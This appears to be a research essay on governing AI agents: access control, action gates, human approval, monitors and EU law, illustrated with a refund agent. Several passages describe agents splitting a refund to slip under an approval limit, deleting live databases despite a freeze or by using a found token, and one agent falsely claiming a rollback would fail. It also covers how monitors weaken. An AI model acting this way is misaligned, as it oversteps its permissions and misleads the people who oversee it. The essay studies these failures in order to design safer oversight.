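Economists study this as the principal-agent problem, in which one party (the principal) relies on another (the agent) to act on its behalf. The ideal solution is a complete contract, which states what the agent should do in every situation. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) explains why people almost never write one. People can't foresee every situation, working out the terms takes time and money, and a court can't enforce a term that depends on something nobody can verify. Even a simple order for peas leaves out what happens if a hurricane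 destroys the crop.

Incomplete contracts between people work because law and custom fill the gaps. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe a worker who earns a fixed amount for each box she carries across a room. One day a vase is in her way. Her contract doesn't mention vases, but she walks around it because she might otherwise have to pay for it, lose her job or feel ashamed. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes ignores the vase.

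That example dates from 2018 and concerns systems that learn from a numerical reward. A current language model has learned a lot of common sense from text and would probably avoid the vase. It has learned much less about what is off limits at a particular firm, where staff may have an unwritten habit of never questioning a customer who mentions a death in the family. The World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2026) points out that agents also lack clear legal status, moral responsibility and any stake in their reputation. A clerk unsure about a $400 payment may ask a colleague for fear of getting into trouble, and the retailer has to find something else to replace that caution in an agent.

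Targets can make the problem worse. A garage that pays its mechanics per completed repair gives them a reason to invent faults, because it can count repairs but can't easily check diagnoses. Similarly, a retailer that keeps whichever prompt closes the most cases per hour may end up with one that leads its agent to pay doubtful claims.

The principal also can't see every choice. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) borrow the management idea of span of control, the number of workers one manager can supervise, and ask how many agents a person could oversee without tiring and missing errors. They also borrow the idea of a zone of indifference, the range of instructions that a subordinate carries out without questioning them. For current models, this range covers roughly everything that doesn't trigger a safety filter or break a standing instruction. A slightly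 wrong request can therefore pass through many agents before any of them objects. Tomašev and colleagues want agents to stop and ask when a request is allowed but ambiguous, but they propose this as part of a framework and report no test of it.

### Permitted actions that break policy together

The retailer requires a clerk's approval for any refund above $500. A customer returns a $1,200 coffee machine, the agent proposes a $1,200 payment, and the payment tool rejects it because it exceeds the limit. The agent then makes three payments of $400. Each payment is within the limit and the customer receives the right amount, but no clerk has reviewed the case. The agent may not have been trying to evade the rule. It received an error and found another way to finish the task. The retailer wants it to do the same when a tracking number contains a typo.

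The limit should therefore apply to the total refunded for each order. A customer with several orders could still collect several refunds of $500, so the retailer probably needs a monthly limit per customer as well.

Several copies of an agent working at once can together exceed a limit that each copy obeys on its own. Wei and Xiong (2026), in *Access Control for Agentic AI*, note that two agents with permission for one purchase each will make two. Suppose a couple complain about the same order, one by email and the other by chat. Two copies of the agent each see that the order has no refunds yet, and each pays $400. To prevent this, each copy has to reserve its amount in a shared record before it pays. Once one copy has reserved $400, the other finds only $100 left. Wei and Xiong prove that reservations keep spending within a shared limit, provided nothing can happen between checking the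 balance and reserving the money. If the payment tool times out, the retailer should keep the reservation until it knows whether the customer got the money.

Different kinds of actions can also cause harm in combination. The refund agent is allowed to read customers' addresses and send emails, so it can email one customer's address to another. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) treats permission to read a document and permission to pass it on as separate decisions.

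The World Economic Forum warns that the parts of a multi-agent system can break policy together even if a firm has certified each one. One response is to check the whole case, not just the latest action. In *PolicyGuide* (2026), a second model reviews the full history before the agent answers each message, while ordinary code tracks each request's progress. Such a reviewer might notice three payments of $400 for one coffee machine. A running total would catch them more reliably, but only if someone had thought to add one.

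### Why access control is not enough

Access control decides whether an identity may perform an operation on an object. According to Wei and Xiong, designers have assumed for sixty years that trusted code determines which requests a program will make. That was true of the retailer's old refund program, whose programmers had already decided when it would pay, so permission to use the payment tool added little risk. An agent chooses its own requests, so the same permission gives it far more power.

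Permissions also don't capture what the user wants done. OAuth, a common standard for giving one service limited access to another, can let an agent make transfers, but *Beyond OAuth* (2026) points out that such a permission can't express "transfer $100 to Bob". An agent with a $500 limit still shouldn't pay $499 when its user said $100. *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (2026) proposes recording what the user asked for and checking each tool call against it.

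This works better for a personal assistant than for the refund agent, whose requests come from customers. A customer who demands $500 for a $60 kettle has a clear purpose that the retailer doesn't share. The retailer has to base the permitted purpose on its own policy and order records, and treat the customer's message only as a claim to check.

Restrictions also tend to disappear when instructions pass from one system to another. In an example from Wei and Xiong, a manager's instruction to send a summary to Alice becomes a credential for sending mail, and the mail service checks only that the credential is valid. Both the credential and the check are correct, but neither limits the recipient to Alice.

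The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe an agent that installs software updates and can write to any file on the company's devices. An employee outside the IT department asks it to apply a security patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it to, no matter who asks. Security engineers call such an agent a confused deputy, meaning a program that carries out actions for someone who lacks the permission to do them. The refund agent can be misused in the same way, since it can open orders that the customer writing to it cannot.

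Many firms still fail at ordinary access control for agents. Wei and Xiong cite a 2026 survey of 7,973 live servers that offer tools through the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting agents to software. About 41% required no authentication. The surveyors also tested 119 servers that used OAuth and found authentication flaws in all of them.

### Identity, privileges and budgets

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise giving each agent its own identity and cryptographic keys, and refusing requests from any agent not on a central register. If the refund agent borrowed a clerk's login, nobody could tell from the log which of them had made a payment. The agencies also recommend checking permissions on every request. In one of their scenarios, a customer-support agent checks permissions only at start-up. An attacker who takes over its scheduling tool can use the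 old approvals to reach account functions, and from there the agents that handle billing and refunds.

Least privilege means giving an identity only the access its work requires. Firms usually grant access by role because issuing employees new permissions for each task is impractical. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) found that task-by-task permissions are feasible for agents, whose tasks arrive as text that software can read. For the cracked kettle, the agent might receive a 15-minute permission to read one customer's orders and refund up to $60 on one of them. However capable the agent is, it can't misuse a permission it never received. But the permissions have to be worked out from the customer's message, and if that step picks the wrong kettle order, the agent will be allowed to make the wrong refund.

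Spending limits reduce the losses from faults nobody foresaw. The agent normally pays out about $5,000 an hour. If a fault made it pay $500 in every case, the total would be about $42,000 an hour. With an hourly cap of $10,000, the agent could pay out at most $20,000 if staff took two hours to notice the fault. The cap won't stop 20 wrong $60 refunds a day, because they total too little to reach it, and it will delay refunds to honest customers in the week after Christmas. The World Economic Forum suggests capping the agent's own running costs too, because an agent stuck in a loop can run up a large bill for model use.

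Agents that pass work to other agents need a rule for passing on authority. Under the World Economic Forum's rule, a sub-agent may do only what both it and the agent that called it are permitted to do. If a payments agent may refund up to $1,000 and the agent that called it only up to $500, the limit for that job is $500. Tomašev and colleagues go further and would pass on only the permissions the sub-task needs, so an agent that looks up deliveries would get no access to payments.

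Neither rule is enough for budgets. A supervisor with $500 could give each of three sub-agents a $500 limit, which would let them spend $1,500 in total. The supervisor has to divide its budget among them, or all of them have to draw on one shared total. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners add that every delegation should expire and leave a record of who granted what to whom. Enforcing these limits in software also avoids a problem with written instructions, which supervisor agents often leave out when they restate a task.

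### How an action gate works

An action gate applies such limits to each action before it happens. *Agentao* (2026), which describes software for running agents, gives its gate three possible decisions: allow the action, ask a person, or deny it. For the cracked kettle, a gate could work like this:

1. The agent proposes a refund of $60 on a particular order, to a particular card. The proposal goes to the gate, not to the payment tool.
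2. The gate looks up the order, its price, any earlier refunds, the card that paid and the result of the identity check. It reads these from the retailer's own records and ignores the agent's description of the case.
3. The gate applies the fixed rules, starting with absolute prohibitions so that no later rule can override them. The refund must not exceed what the customer paid, for example.
4. The gate checks the totals for the order, the customer and the hour, and reserves $60 from each.
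5. The gate allows the payment, holds it for a clerk, or blocks it. If it blocks the payment, it tells the agent why, so that the agent can try something else.
6. The gate logs the proposal, the records it read, the rule that decided the case and the outcome.

The retailer also has to decide what happens when the gate breaks down. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, let the action go ahead so that bugs in their gates wouldn't block legitimate actions. That is reasonable in an experiment, but a gate in front of a payment tool should hold the payment.

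Reddy and colleagues tested their gates on 50 airline tasks from τ²-bench, a later version of τ-bench. The tools carry out any well-formed request, even one that the airline's policy forbids. With GPT-4o mini, a small and now dated model, 78% of failures were silent errors, meaning that no tool reported them. Adding four gates raised the success rate from 29.6% to 42.0%, and a repeat with three times as many runs gave almost the same gain. With the stronger GPT-5.2, success rose from 61.2% to 71.6%. The researchers didn't repeat that test, and the 95% interval for the gain runs from 0.4 to 20.8 percentage points.

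One gate produced almost all of the smaller model's improvement. It checked whether a booking qualified for cancellation, and all 161 of its blocks were correct. Another gate was wrong about 19 of every 20 times it blocked an action (5% precision), so firms have to audit their gates as well as their agents. Gates also added little in a retail test where the tools already enforced their own rules. Even with all four gates, the smaller model failed 58% of the airline tasks, because a gate can stop a wrong cancellation but doesn't supply the correct action.

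*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) reports a test closer to the retailer's work. The shop's policy allowed refunds only to the original payment method or an existing gift card. A simulated customer demanded a refund through PayPal and threatened to complain. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the rule in its instructions and still broke it. When software compared the payment method with the order, the agent refused and passed the customer to a member of staff.

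Hong, She and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, found that fixed software checks could enforce 74% of the policy rules in three benchmarks. Of those, 95% needed only simple checks. When the rules appeared only in the prompt, agents broke enforceable ones in 20% to 78% of tasks. Software checks eliminated a large class of these violations, and agents completed as many tasks as before or more, perhaps because they could learn from a blocked action what to correct. Enforcement also seems to have little effect on speed. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) reports that it changed average running time by less than 7% in similar tests.

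The 74% is probably too optimistic for most firms, because the researchers could analyse only benchmarks whose designers had already written clear rules. Of the 80 agent security and safety benchmarks they reviewed, 85% had no verifiable rules. A retailer that tells its clerks to use good judgement has a similar problem.

### The precedent of an independent safety layer

Control engineers have long put a trusted safety layer around a controller they don't trust. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes a standard design with three parts. A high-performance controller normally runs the system, although nobody can guarantee that it is safe. A much simpler, safe controller serves as the backup, and a monitor determines when to switch to it. In a chemical plant, for example, the high-performance controller could adjust a reactor for the best yield. If the temperature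 neared its limit, the monitor would switch to the simple controller, which would cool the reactor.

*Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (2026) explains that engineers should be able to retrain or replace the controller without repeating the safety argument, because that argument depends on the monitor and not on the controller behind it. This would suit a retailer that edits its prompt every Monday, because its tests of the gate would remain valid after each edit. But the paper also warns that a widely used way of certifying such systems violates the conditions that make this possible. A simpler reason for caution is that a new model may propose kinds of bad payment that the retailer's earlier tests of the gate didn't include.

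The design works for the reactor because temperature is a number and engineers know which values are dangerous. Agents often fail in ways that nobody can express as a limit. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) draws this distinction for agents that manage cloud systems, where a valid command can still be the wrong one. *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (2026) describes adapting such safety methods to language models as an open question.

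If the agent picks the wrong one of the two kettle orders, the gate still allows the payment, because the amount matches the price, the card matches the order, and the total is within every limit. A rule that holds any refund when the account contains two identical orders would catch this mistake, and it is easy to write once someone has thought of it. No comparable rule can determine whether a photograph shows damage that happened in transit or from a fall in the kitchen, or whether a third broken kettle in one year is fraud or bad luck.

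For questions like these, a firm could add another model to the gate. *Think Before You Act* (2026) combines fixed checks with a model whose probability must reach a set threshold before the action goes ahead. Such a gate covers more of the policy, but the model can also make errors and may miss the same problems as the agent. The retailer should probably let the model hold payments but never let it override a fixed rule.

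The safety layer also needs a safe fallback, which for the refund agent is a queue of cases for clerks. If the gate holds 15% of cases, the clerks receive 300 a day and, at ten minutes each, need 50 hours to settle them. A payment can't go to the wrong person while it is held, but the customer has to wait, and the outcome depends on how well the clerks review the case.

### Three written schemes

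Three documents from 2026 set out how a firm should record and control an agent's authority. Holmström (2026), in *Managing at the Jagged AI Frontier*, an article from City University of Hong Kong Press, proposes a delegation contract, which is an internal record for one workflow, not a legal agreement. The World Economic Forum, with the consultancy Capgemini, proposes an Agent Capability and Authorization Profile. Guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and five partner agencies mainly lists security controls.

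| | Delegation contract | Authorization profile | Six-agency guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | August 2026 | May 2026 | May 2026 |
| Scope | One workflow | One deployment of an agent or group of agents | All of a firm's agents |
| Levels of authority | Three autonomy tiers | Permitted, conditional and prohibited actions | Low-risk tasks only, with autonomy growing in steps |
| Main requirements | Purpose, permissions, evidence before acting, reasons to stop, a way to revoke authority | Seven sections, from identity and scope to sign-offs, with approval at the end of each of three phases | Separate identities, least privilege, a check on every request, expiring delegations, human approval for high-impact actions |
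| Who answers for the agent | A named manager | A deployment owner and a risk owner | Whoever the firm's own policy names |
| Reported trial | None | None | None |

Holmström's tiers describe how much an agent may do without a person. In Tier 1 (Advisory), the refund agent would draft a decision and a clerk would make the payment. In Tier 2 (Conditional Automation), the agent could pay by itself only when specified evidence and checks were in place. In Tier 3 (Delegated Execution), it could handle a defined class of routine cases from start to finish, within limits and with logging. One agent can be in different tiers for different cases, such as Tier 2 for damaged kettles and Tier 1 for anything above $500. The line between Tiers 1 and 2 is clearer than the line between Tiers 2 and 3, because a person reviews each decision beforehand in Tier 1 but not in Tier 2.

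Holmström's main argument is that "capability is not authority". Evidence that a model can classify refund requests doesn't establish that it should be allowed to pay them. Firms often hand over authority without deciding to, for example by putting a "send" button next to the agent's draft. In Holmström's own example, a billing agent may send a standard reply about an invoice if the records match, but may not waive a fee or close a complaint from a customer in hardship.

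The firm still has to turn a sentence like that into a software check. The World Economic Forum deals with this more directly by requiring a technical control for every limit before the project can leave the design phase. The six agencies supply many of the controls but say little about which business decisions to delegate, though they insist that people decide when an action needs approval and that agents can't change their own privileges. A firm could reasonably use the contract to decide what the agent may do, the profile to check that each limit has a control, and the guidance to choose the controls.

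The schemes differ on how often a firm has to renew its approval. Holmström lists any change of prompt as a reason to recertify the agent, so the retailer would have to recertify 52 times a year. The World Economic Forum requires a new authorization only if a change affects what the agent is allowed to do in practice. This is less burdensome, but it relies on the firm to recognize which changes have that effect.

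There is no evidence yet that firms using any of these schemes have fewer failures. Holmström's example is invented, and the World Economic Forum drew on workshops and interviews. The six agencies acknowledge that gaps in current evaluation methods make it nearly impossible to validate an agent's security reliably. The evidence for action gates is better, but it comes from benchmarks.

### The case against tight scripting

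A firm could avoid most of these problems by scripting each of the agent's steps, but it would then lose the flexibility it bought the agent for. If the retailer wrote a rule for every blurred photograph and late parcel, it would end up with a longer version of its old refund program that costs more to run. The World Economic Forum classifies a fully scripted workflow as ordinary automation.

The economics of delegation offers another argument against close control, but it applies less well to AI agents. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe a model in which employees put less effort into learning about their work if a well-informed manager is likely to overrule them. A current refund agent is unlikely to reduce its effort for this reason, but tight rules still hurt the retailer when they forbid good decisions.

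The six agencies recommend explicit control flows that keep an agent within its authorized objectives, and they prioritize containing risk over gains in efficiency. That is sensible for tasks where a mistake is hard to reverse, and a fixed workflow may well be the better choice for them.

In many other cases, though, a firm can limit an agent's authority without prescribing its steps. Wei and Xiong propose defining authority by its effects: what the agent may read, what it may disclose and to whom, what it may change, and how much it may spend. The retailer could require that every refund follow an identity check, go to the card used for the purchase, and keep the total refunded on the order at or below $500. Within those limits, the agent could ask for a photograph, query the carrier or offer a replacement, in whatever order suits the case. But it could also approve every doubtful $60 claim,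 because limits on effects cap the size of a mistake but don't improve the agent's judgement.

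## Can human approval make up for an unreliable agent?

The retailer could stop the refund agent from paying every doubtful $60 claim by having a clerk approve each case before payment. Suppose a well-designed screen cuts each check from the three minutes estimated earlier to two. Reviewing 2,000 cases a day would then take about 67 hours. A clerk who reviews for seven hours of a shift can check 210 cases, so the retailer would need nine or ten full-time reviewers on duty every day.

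If the agent gets 10% of cases wrong and the reviewers catch them all, redoing those cases adds 33 hours, and the retailer still saves 70% of the labour of settling every case by hand. A better agent adds little to that saving. Cutting the error rate to 1% reduces the rework to about three hours, but the review still takes 67 hours. Review is then 95% of the remaining work, and reviewers find nothing wrong in 99 of every 100 cases. Tori Paulman, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, calls this kind of arrangement a "human approval factory" in TechTarget's *Controlling AI models is harder than building them*.

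Reviewers would have to catch 99% of the errors to cut the error rate customers experience from 10% to 0.1%.

### How many errors reviewers catch

Anthropic ran the largest recent test of human approval on Claude Code, its programming agent, which can ask the user's permission before running a command. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes the study, which had 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. About 17% refused when the command came early in a session, but about 5% refused after 50 or more prompts.

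Anthropic published these figures to support replacing manual approval with its own automated check. The testers' own files were also not at risk, which probably made them less careful. But the danger in the test was obvious, and a refund for the wrong one of two kettle orders would be much harder to spot.

People approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts in ordinary use, and they reject 39% of the plans it shows them. The approval rate alone is weak evidence of careless review, because a careful reviewer would also approve 97% of the commands if 97% were fine. Some of the rejections must reflect preferences rather than errors, but people seem to review a plan more carefully than a command that comes late in a long series of prompts.

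*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested subtler errors. In the study, 36 people each worked on six Python programming tasks with an AI agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, visibly failed the supplied checks in two, and passed them despite a hidden defect in two. Participants resolved 28 of 71 hidden defects, or 39%. When they missed one, they rated their confidence in the result at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of cases. The seven advanced programmers caught 57% of the hidden defects and the six beginners caught 17%, though both groups were small. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference, which suggests that the retailer should choose reviewers who know refunds well over those who know AI well.

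People miss many errors in each other's work too. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) summarises two trials of scientific peer review on papers with known flaws. In one, 203 reviewers found about a third of ten major errors. In the other, 522 reviewers found an average of 2.6 out of nine, and short training helped only modestly.

A refund is simpler to check than a program or a scientific paper, so clerks may well catch a larger share of errors. But if they caught only 39%, about 120 of the day's 200 wrong decisions would still go through. The retailer would be paying for 67 hours of review a day to cut the error rate from 10% to 6%.

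### Why reviewers miss errors

Errors become harder to notice as they become rarer. A clerk who reviews 210 cases a day sees 21 wrong decisions if the agent errs in 10% of cases, two if it errs in 1%, and about one a week if it errs in 0.1%. Vigilance may fade quickly. In a study by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants caught 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when a single correct task came in between, though the second figure comes from just six people. Two thirds of the tasks in this study contained a defect, so the participants had far more reason to be suspicious than a refund clerk would.

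Repetition also causes approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) cautions that a long run of approvals may reflect habit, tiredness or pressure to deliver rather than growing trust. Many users avoid the prompts entirely. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that inadequate user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had switched on automatic approval, and 31 involved prompts that didn't explain what the command would do. A prompt that reads "Refund $60 for a cracked kettle?" has the same defect, because it omits the second kettle order.

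Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated suggestion and discount evidence against it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI system's suggestions and were less likely to correct wrong ones when doing so took extra effort. The retailer's clerks would face the same temptation, since approving a refund takes one click and rejecting it takes ten minutes of work.

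The evidence on automation bias is mixed, however. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found it and four that didn't. Several of the nine used online workers with no stake in the task, and the effect was much weaker when experts did work that resembled their own jobs. This is a good reason to expect experienced clerks to be less prone to it than online workers.

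### Bainbridge's irony

As a system does more by itself, its operators get less practice and know less about what it is doing, yet they must take over when something unusual happens. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this in 1983 as an "irony of automation". The refund agent would settle the easy cases and leave the hardest to clerks who had spent the past year approving its decisions and had little recent practice making their own.

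Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, apply this argument to AI agents and go further, concluding that "oversight degrades the overseer". They base this on a review of other people's research, including studies of skill loss and reduced vigilance after long use of automation, and interviews in which experienced programmers assumed that an agent would do what its plan described and that code was correct if it passed its tests. Much of the research on long-term effects concerns other kinds of work, such as essay writing. Months of approving agents' actions could plausibly weaken a clerk's judgement, but nobody seems to have measured this. Anthropic's experiment provides more direct evidence of decline within a single session.

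People may not adapt to overseeing agents as they did to using search engines. Mitchell and colleagues argue that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, whereas an agent's overseer has to keep track of a plan while the agent carries it out. They also warn of a feedback loop in which tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, and agents trained on those approvals may learn to produce reports that are easy to approve. They don't present a measured case of this.

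### Improving the review

The paper's proposals include breaks and rotation, regular practice without AI, grouping related actions into one review, and removing output targets that reward quick approval. Most of these ideas come from earlier research on automation, but the paper doesn't test them on people who oversee agents.

Some of these proposals would cost the retailer a lot. One has reviewers record their own decision before they see the agent's, so that its answer can't influence theirs. A clerk would then have to settle each case from scratch, which takes ten minutes instead of two and cancels the entire saving. The retailer could afford this only for a sample of cases.

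Planting errors takes much less work. If the retailer slipped 20 false proposals a day into the review queue, each reviewer would see about two. After 20 days, the retailer would have 400 results, enough to estimate the team's catch rate to within about five percentage points. Mitchell and colleagues warn that this kind of monitoring is also workplace surveillance, and a firm could misuse the results in performance reviews.

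Telling reviewers what they missed may help as well. In the programming study, participants saw their results after the first three tasks, and the share of hidden defects they caught rose from 28% to 51%. Practice could explain some of that rise.

Better screens have had less success. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 people, on an agent that uses a web browser. In one task, the agent had to compare the prices of an aquarium's annual passes and daily tickets. Six times it estimated a youth price it couldn't find, and only three participants noticed. The researchers then built an interface that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it, but their accuracy didn't meaningfully improve, and they were more confident when they missed something.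 In an earlier round, participants often accepted a wrong answer because the agent's steps looked reasonable. A clerk could make the same mistake in the kettle case.

### Alternatives to approving every case

A firm can use its reviewers' time more selectively. The table assumes that the refund agent gets 1% of cases wrong, or 20 a day, and that 100 cases a day involve large payments.

| Approach | Staff time per day | Main use | What it misses |
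|---|---|---|---|
| Approve only high-severity actions | 17 hours, at ten minutes a case | Prevents expensive mistakes | Small errors, and serious ones in cases that look minor |
| Audit 100 random cases | 3.3 hours | Measures the error rate and reveals sudden changes | Rare errors, and harm already done |
| Review by exception | Depends on the number of flags | Directs attention to doubtful cases | Errors that neither the agent nor a monitor recognises |
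| Power to stop the agent | Someone always on call | Limits a fault that is spreading | Everything that happens before someone notices |

If clerks approve only high-severity actions, they have fewer cases to review and more time for each. But it is hard to decide which actions are severe. Payment size is a poor guide, because the agent can disclose a customer's address while settling a $60 claim. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that approval prompts should show whether an action can be undone, which would help clerks see which actions need the most care.

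People can also exercise control before the agent starts. Dhanorkar and Passi (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* and found that the developers restricted agents in advance and planned work with them, as well as watching them and checking the results. At the retailer, a manager could decide once whether a blurred photograph is good enough for claims under $100, so that clerks would no longer have to decide it hundreds of times.

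Random audits work best for measuring how often an agent makes mistakes. Suppose a model update raises the error rate from 1% to 5%, and the retailer investigates whenever it finds four or more errors in the day's 100 audited cases. It has a 74% chance of noticing the increase on the first day, and would have a false alarm about once every 54 days if the rate had stayed at 1%. By the end of that first day, the agent has made about 80 more mistakes than usual. If a serious error happens in one case in 100,000, auditors checking 100 cases a day would find an example about once every 1,000 days. These figures hold only if the auditors recognise every error they see.

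Review by exception sends people only the cases that the agent or a monitor marks as doubtful. An agent's own confidence is a weak basis for choosing those cases, given the discrimination scores in the Princeton tests. The leading AI companies rely heavily on monitors instead. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) reports that Anthropic's monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of agents' work a week, of which people review about 50. It estimates that people see at most 0.0001% of the agents' activity. At that rate, the retailer's staff would look at one refund case every 500 days.

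Being able to stop the agent helps only if someone notices a problem. The agent handles 83 cases an hour, so a fault that goes unnoticed for two hours affects up to 167. Stopping the agent mid-case can also cause errors. If it has paid a refund but not yet updated the order record, it may pay again when it restarts. The retailer needs a stop procedure that finishes or reverses the current case and starts no new ones.

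Experienced users of Claude Code seem to move from approving actions towards interrupting the agent. According to *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice*, a summary of an Anthropic study of millions of interactions, about 20% of sessions start out fully auto-approved, and the share grows as users gain experience. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) adds that experienced users also interrupt the agent more often. Interrupting can work for a programmer watching one agent on a screen, but nobody can watch 2,000 refunds closely enough to do the same.

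### Automated monitors

Anthropic also ran the dangerous commands from its experiment through an automated check, which blocked 89% of them. The testers, reviewing out of habit, refused only six of the 116 commands that the check allowed, so adding their review would have raised the catch rate to just 89.6%.

A harder test used 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what its user wanted. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that the check missed 17% of them, with an uncertainty range of roughly 9% to 30%. The check also wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. Anthropic says it is no substitute for careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure. The company's data show that human review is rarely careful, but they don't measure how well a specialist would review a single important decision with ten minutes to do it.

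Applied to the refund agent, those rates show how much the clerks' workload depends on false alarms. If 20 of the agent's 6,000 daily changes are wrong, the monitor catches about 17 and wrongly flags 24 others. Clerks could check all 41 in under an hour and a half. Anthropic also tested a faster, more cautious version that missed only 6.6% of the real cases but wrongly flagged 8.5% of ordinary actions. It would catch about 19 of the 20 errors but also raise 508 false alarms. The clerks would then need nearly 18 hours a day to check the flags, and with only about one flag in 28 real, they would again be looking for rare errors among mostly correct changes.

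AI reviewers can also stop checking. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), a Claude model reviewed drafts of financial briefs and could look up the original figures. In 96% of its reviews, it made either all nine possible lookups or none. It switched from none to all somewhere between 2% and 5% as the error rate it was told to expect increased. This is one model on one task, but a firm that tells its AI reviewer that an agent rarely makes errors may cause the reviewer to skip its checks.

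Monitors may become less dependable as agents improve. The UK AI Security Institute tested leading models before their release and reported that many of the properties that let monitors catch undesirable behaviour were weakening, some faster than it had expected (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, December 2026). OpenAI also expects more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their written reasoning (*What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, 2026). The retailer can rely less on that reasoning by comparing each payment with its own order records, as the action gate does.

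### What EU law asks of overseers

The EU's AI Act legally requires human oversight of high-risk systems. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, monitor it for anomalies, stay aware of automation bias, interpret its output, override it, and stop it in a safe state. According to *EU AI Act human oversight*, firms that use such a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

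None of these duties applies yet. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that amendments published in July moved the main deadline, which covers uses listed in Annex III of the Act such as hiring and credit scoring, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Systems covered by existing EU product-safety law, such as medical devices, have until 2 August 2028. A refund agent probably falls outside both groups, but an agent that decides who gets credit would fall under Annex III.

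Parts of Article 14 look achievable. A firm can build a stop button, give someone the authority to use it, and teach staff what the system does badly. Spotting anomalies in a long run of plausible output looks much harder, according to the research. Making people aware of the risk doesn't seem to be enough either. Dissanayake and colleagues told participants that the supplied checks covered only basic functionality, but they still missed 61% of the hidden defects.

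Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires human oversight in proportion to a system's risks, autonomy and context. It doesn't require approval of every action, which leaves firms room to rely on audits, limits and selective approval. Nor does it require anyone to measure how many errors the overseers catch.

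## What has gone wrong in production, and who bore the cost?

Unlike tests, incidents in production (operational systems) show how much harm a failure causes and who bears it. Public evidence about these incidents is limited, though. Most accounts come from the person who suffered the loss or from a company defending itself, and some rely on an explanation that the agent wrote.

### Two deleted databases

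In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of a community for software companies, was trying out a programming agent from Replit, whose platform builds apps from plain-language requests. Fortune (2025) reported that the project was under a "code and action freeze", which was supposed to prevent any change to live systems. The agent deleted the live database anyway, wiping records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. Its instructions also required it to show every proposed change before making it (SFist, 2025). The freeze was evidently only an instruction, because the agent could still write to the live data.

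The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback would not work. This was wrong, and Lemkin recovered the data by hand. If he had believed the agent, he might have started rebuilding months of work unnecessarily. Replit's chief executive called the deletion unacceptable. The company separated development databases from live ones, improved its rollback system and began work on a mode in which the agent can only plan. It also offered Lemkin a refund.

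In its messages to Lemkin, the agent blamed the deletion on panic over empty query results. This is weak evidence of the cause because models' explanations of their own decisions are unreliable.

PocketOS had a similar loss nine months later. It makes software that car rental firms use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. In April 2026 its programming agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, hit a credential problem during a routine task. According to Particle.news' *AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, the agent searched local files, found an access token for the company's cloud provider, Railway, and used it to delete the storage volume that held the live database and its backups. Staff had created the token to manage web addresses, but it allowed any operation, and Railway's software did not require confirmation before the deletion.

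The outage lasted 30 hours, according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, PocketOS founder Crane wrote that some customers "literally cannot operate their businesses without us". The outage therefore also harmed car rental firms that had no say in how PocketOS used its agent. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”* reports that PocketOS eventually got its data back, but warns that some of the details come from the chatbot. Railway has since changed its software to delay deletions.

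TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* reports that Crane blamed the surrounding systems more than the model. That seems fair, since the token and the location of the backups turned the agent's bad guess into a 30-hour outage.

A loss in October 2026 may have been harder to repair. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* reports that an agent with access to a production server wiped a finished season. Landymore (2026), in *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show*, identifies the show as a Swedish reality competition. Both outlets say "reportedly", so this case deserves less weight than the other two.

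### Amazon's two disputed cases

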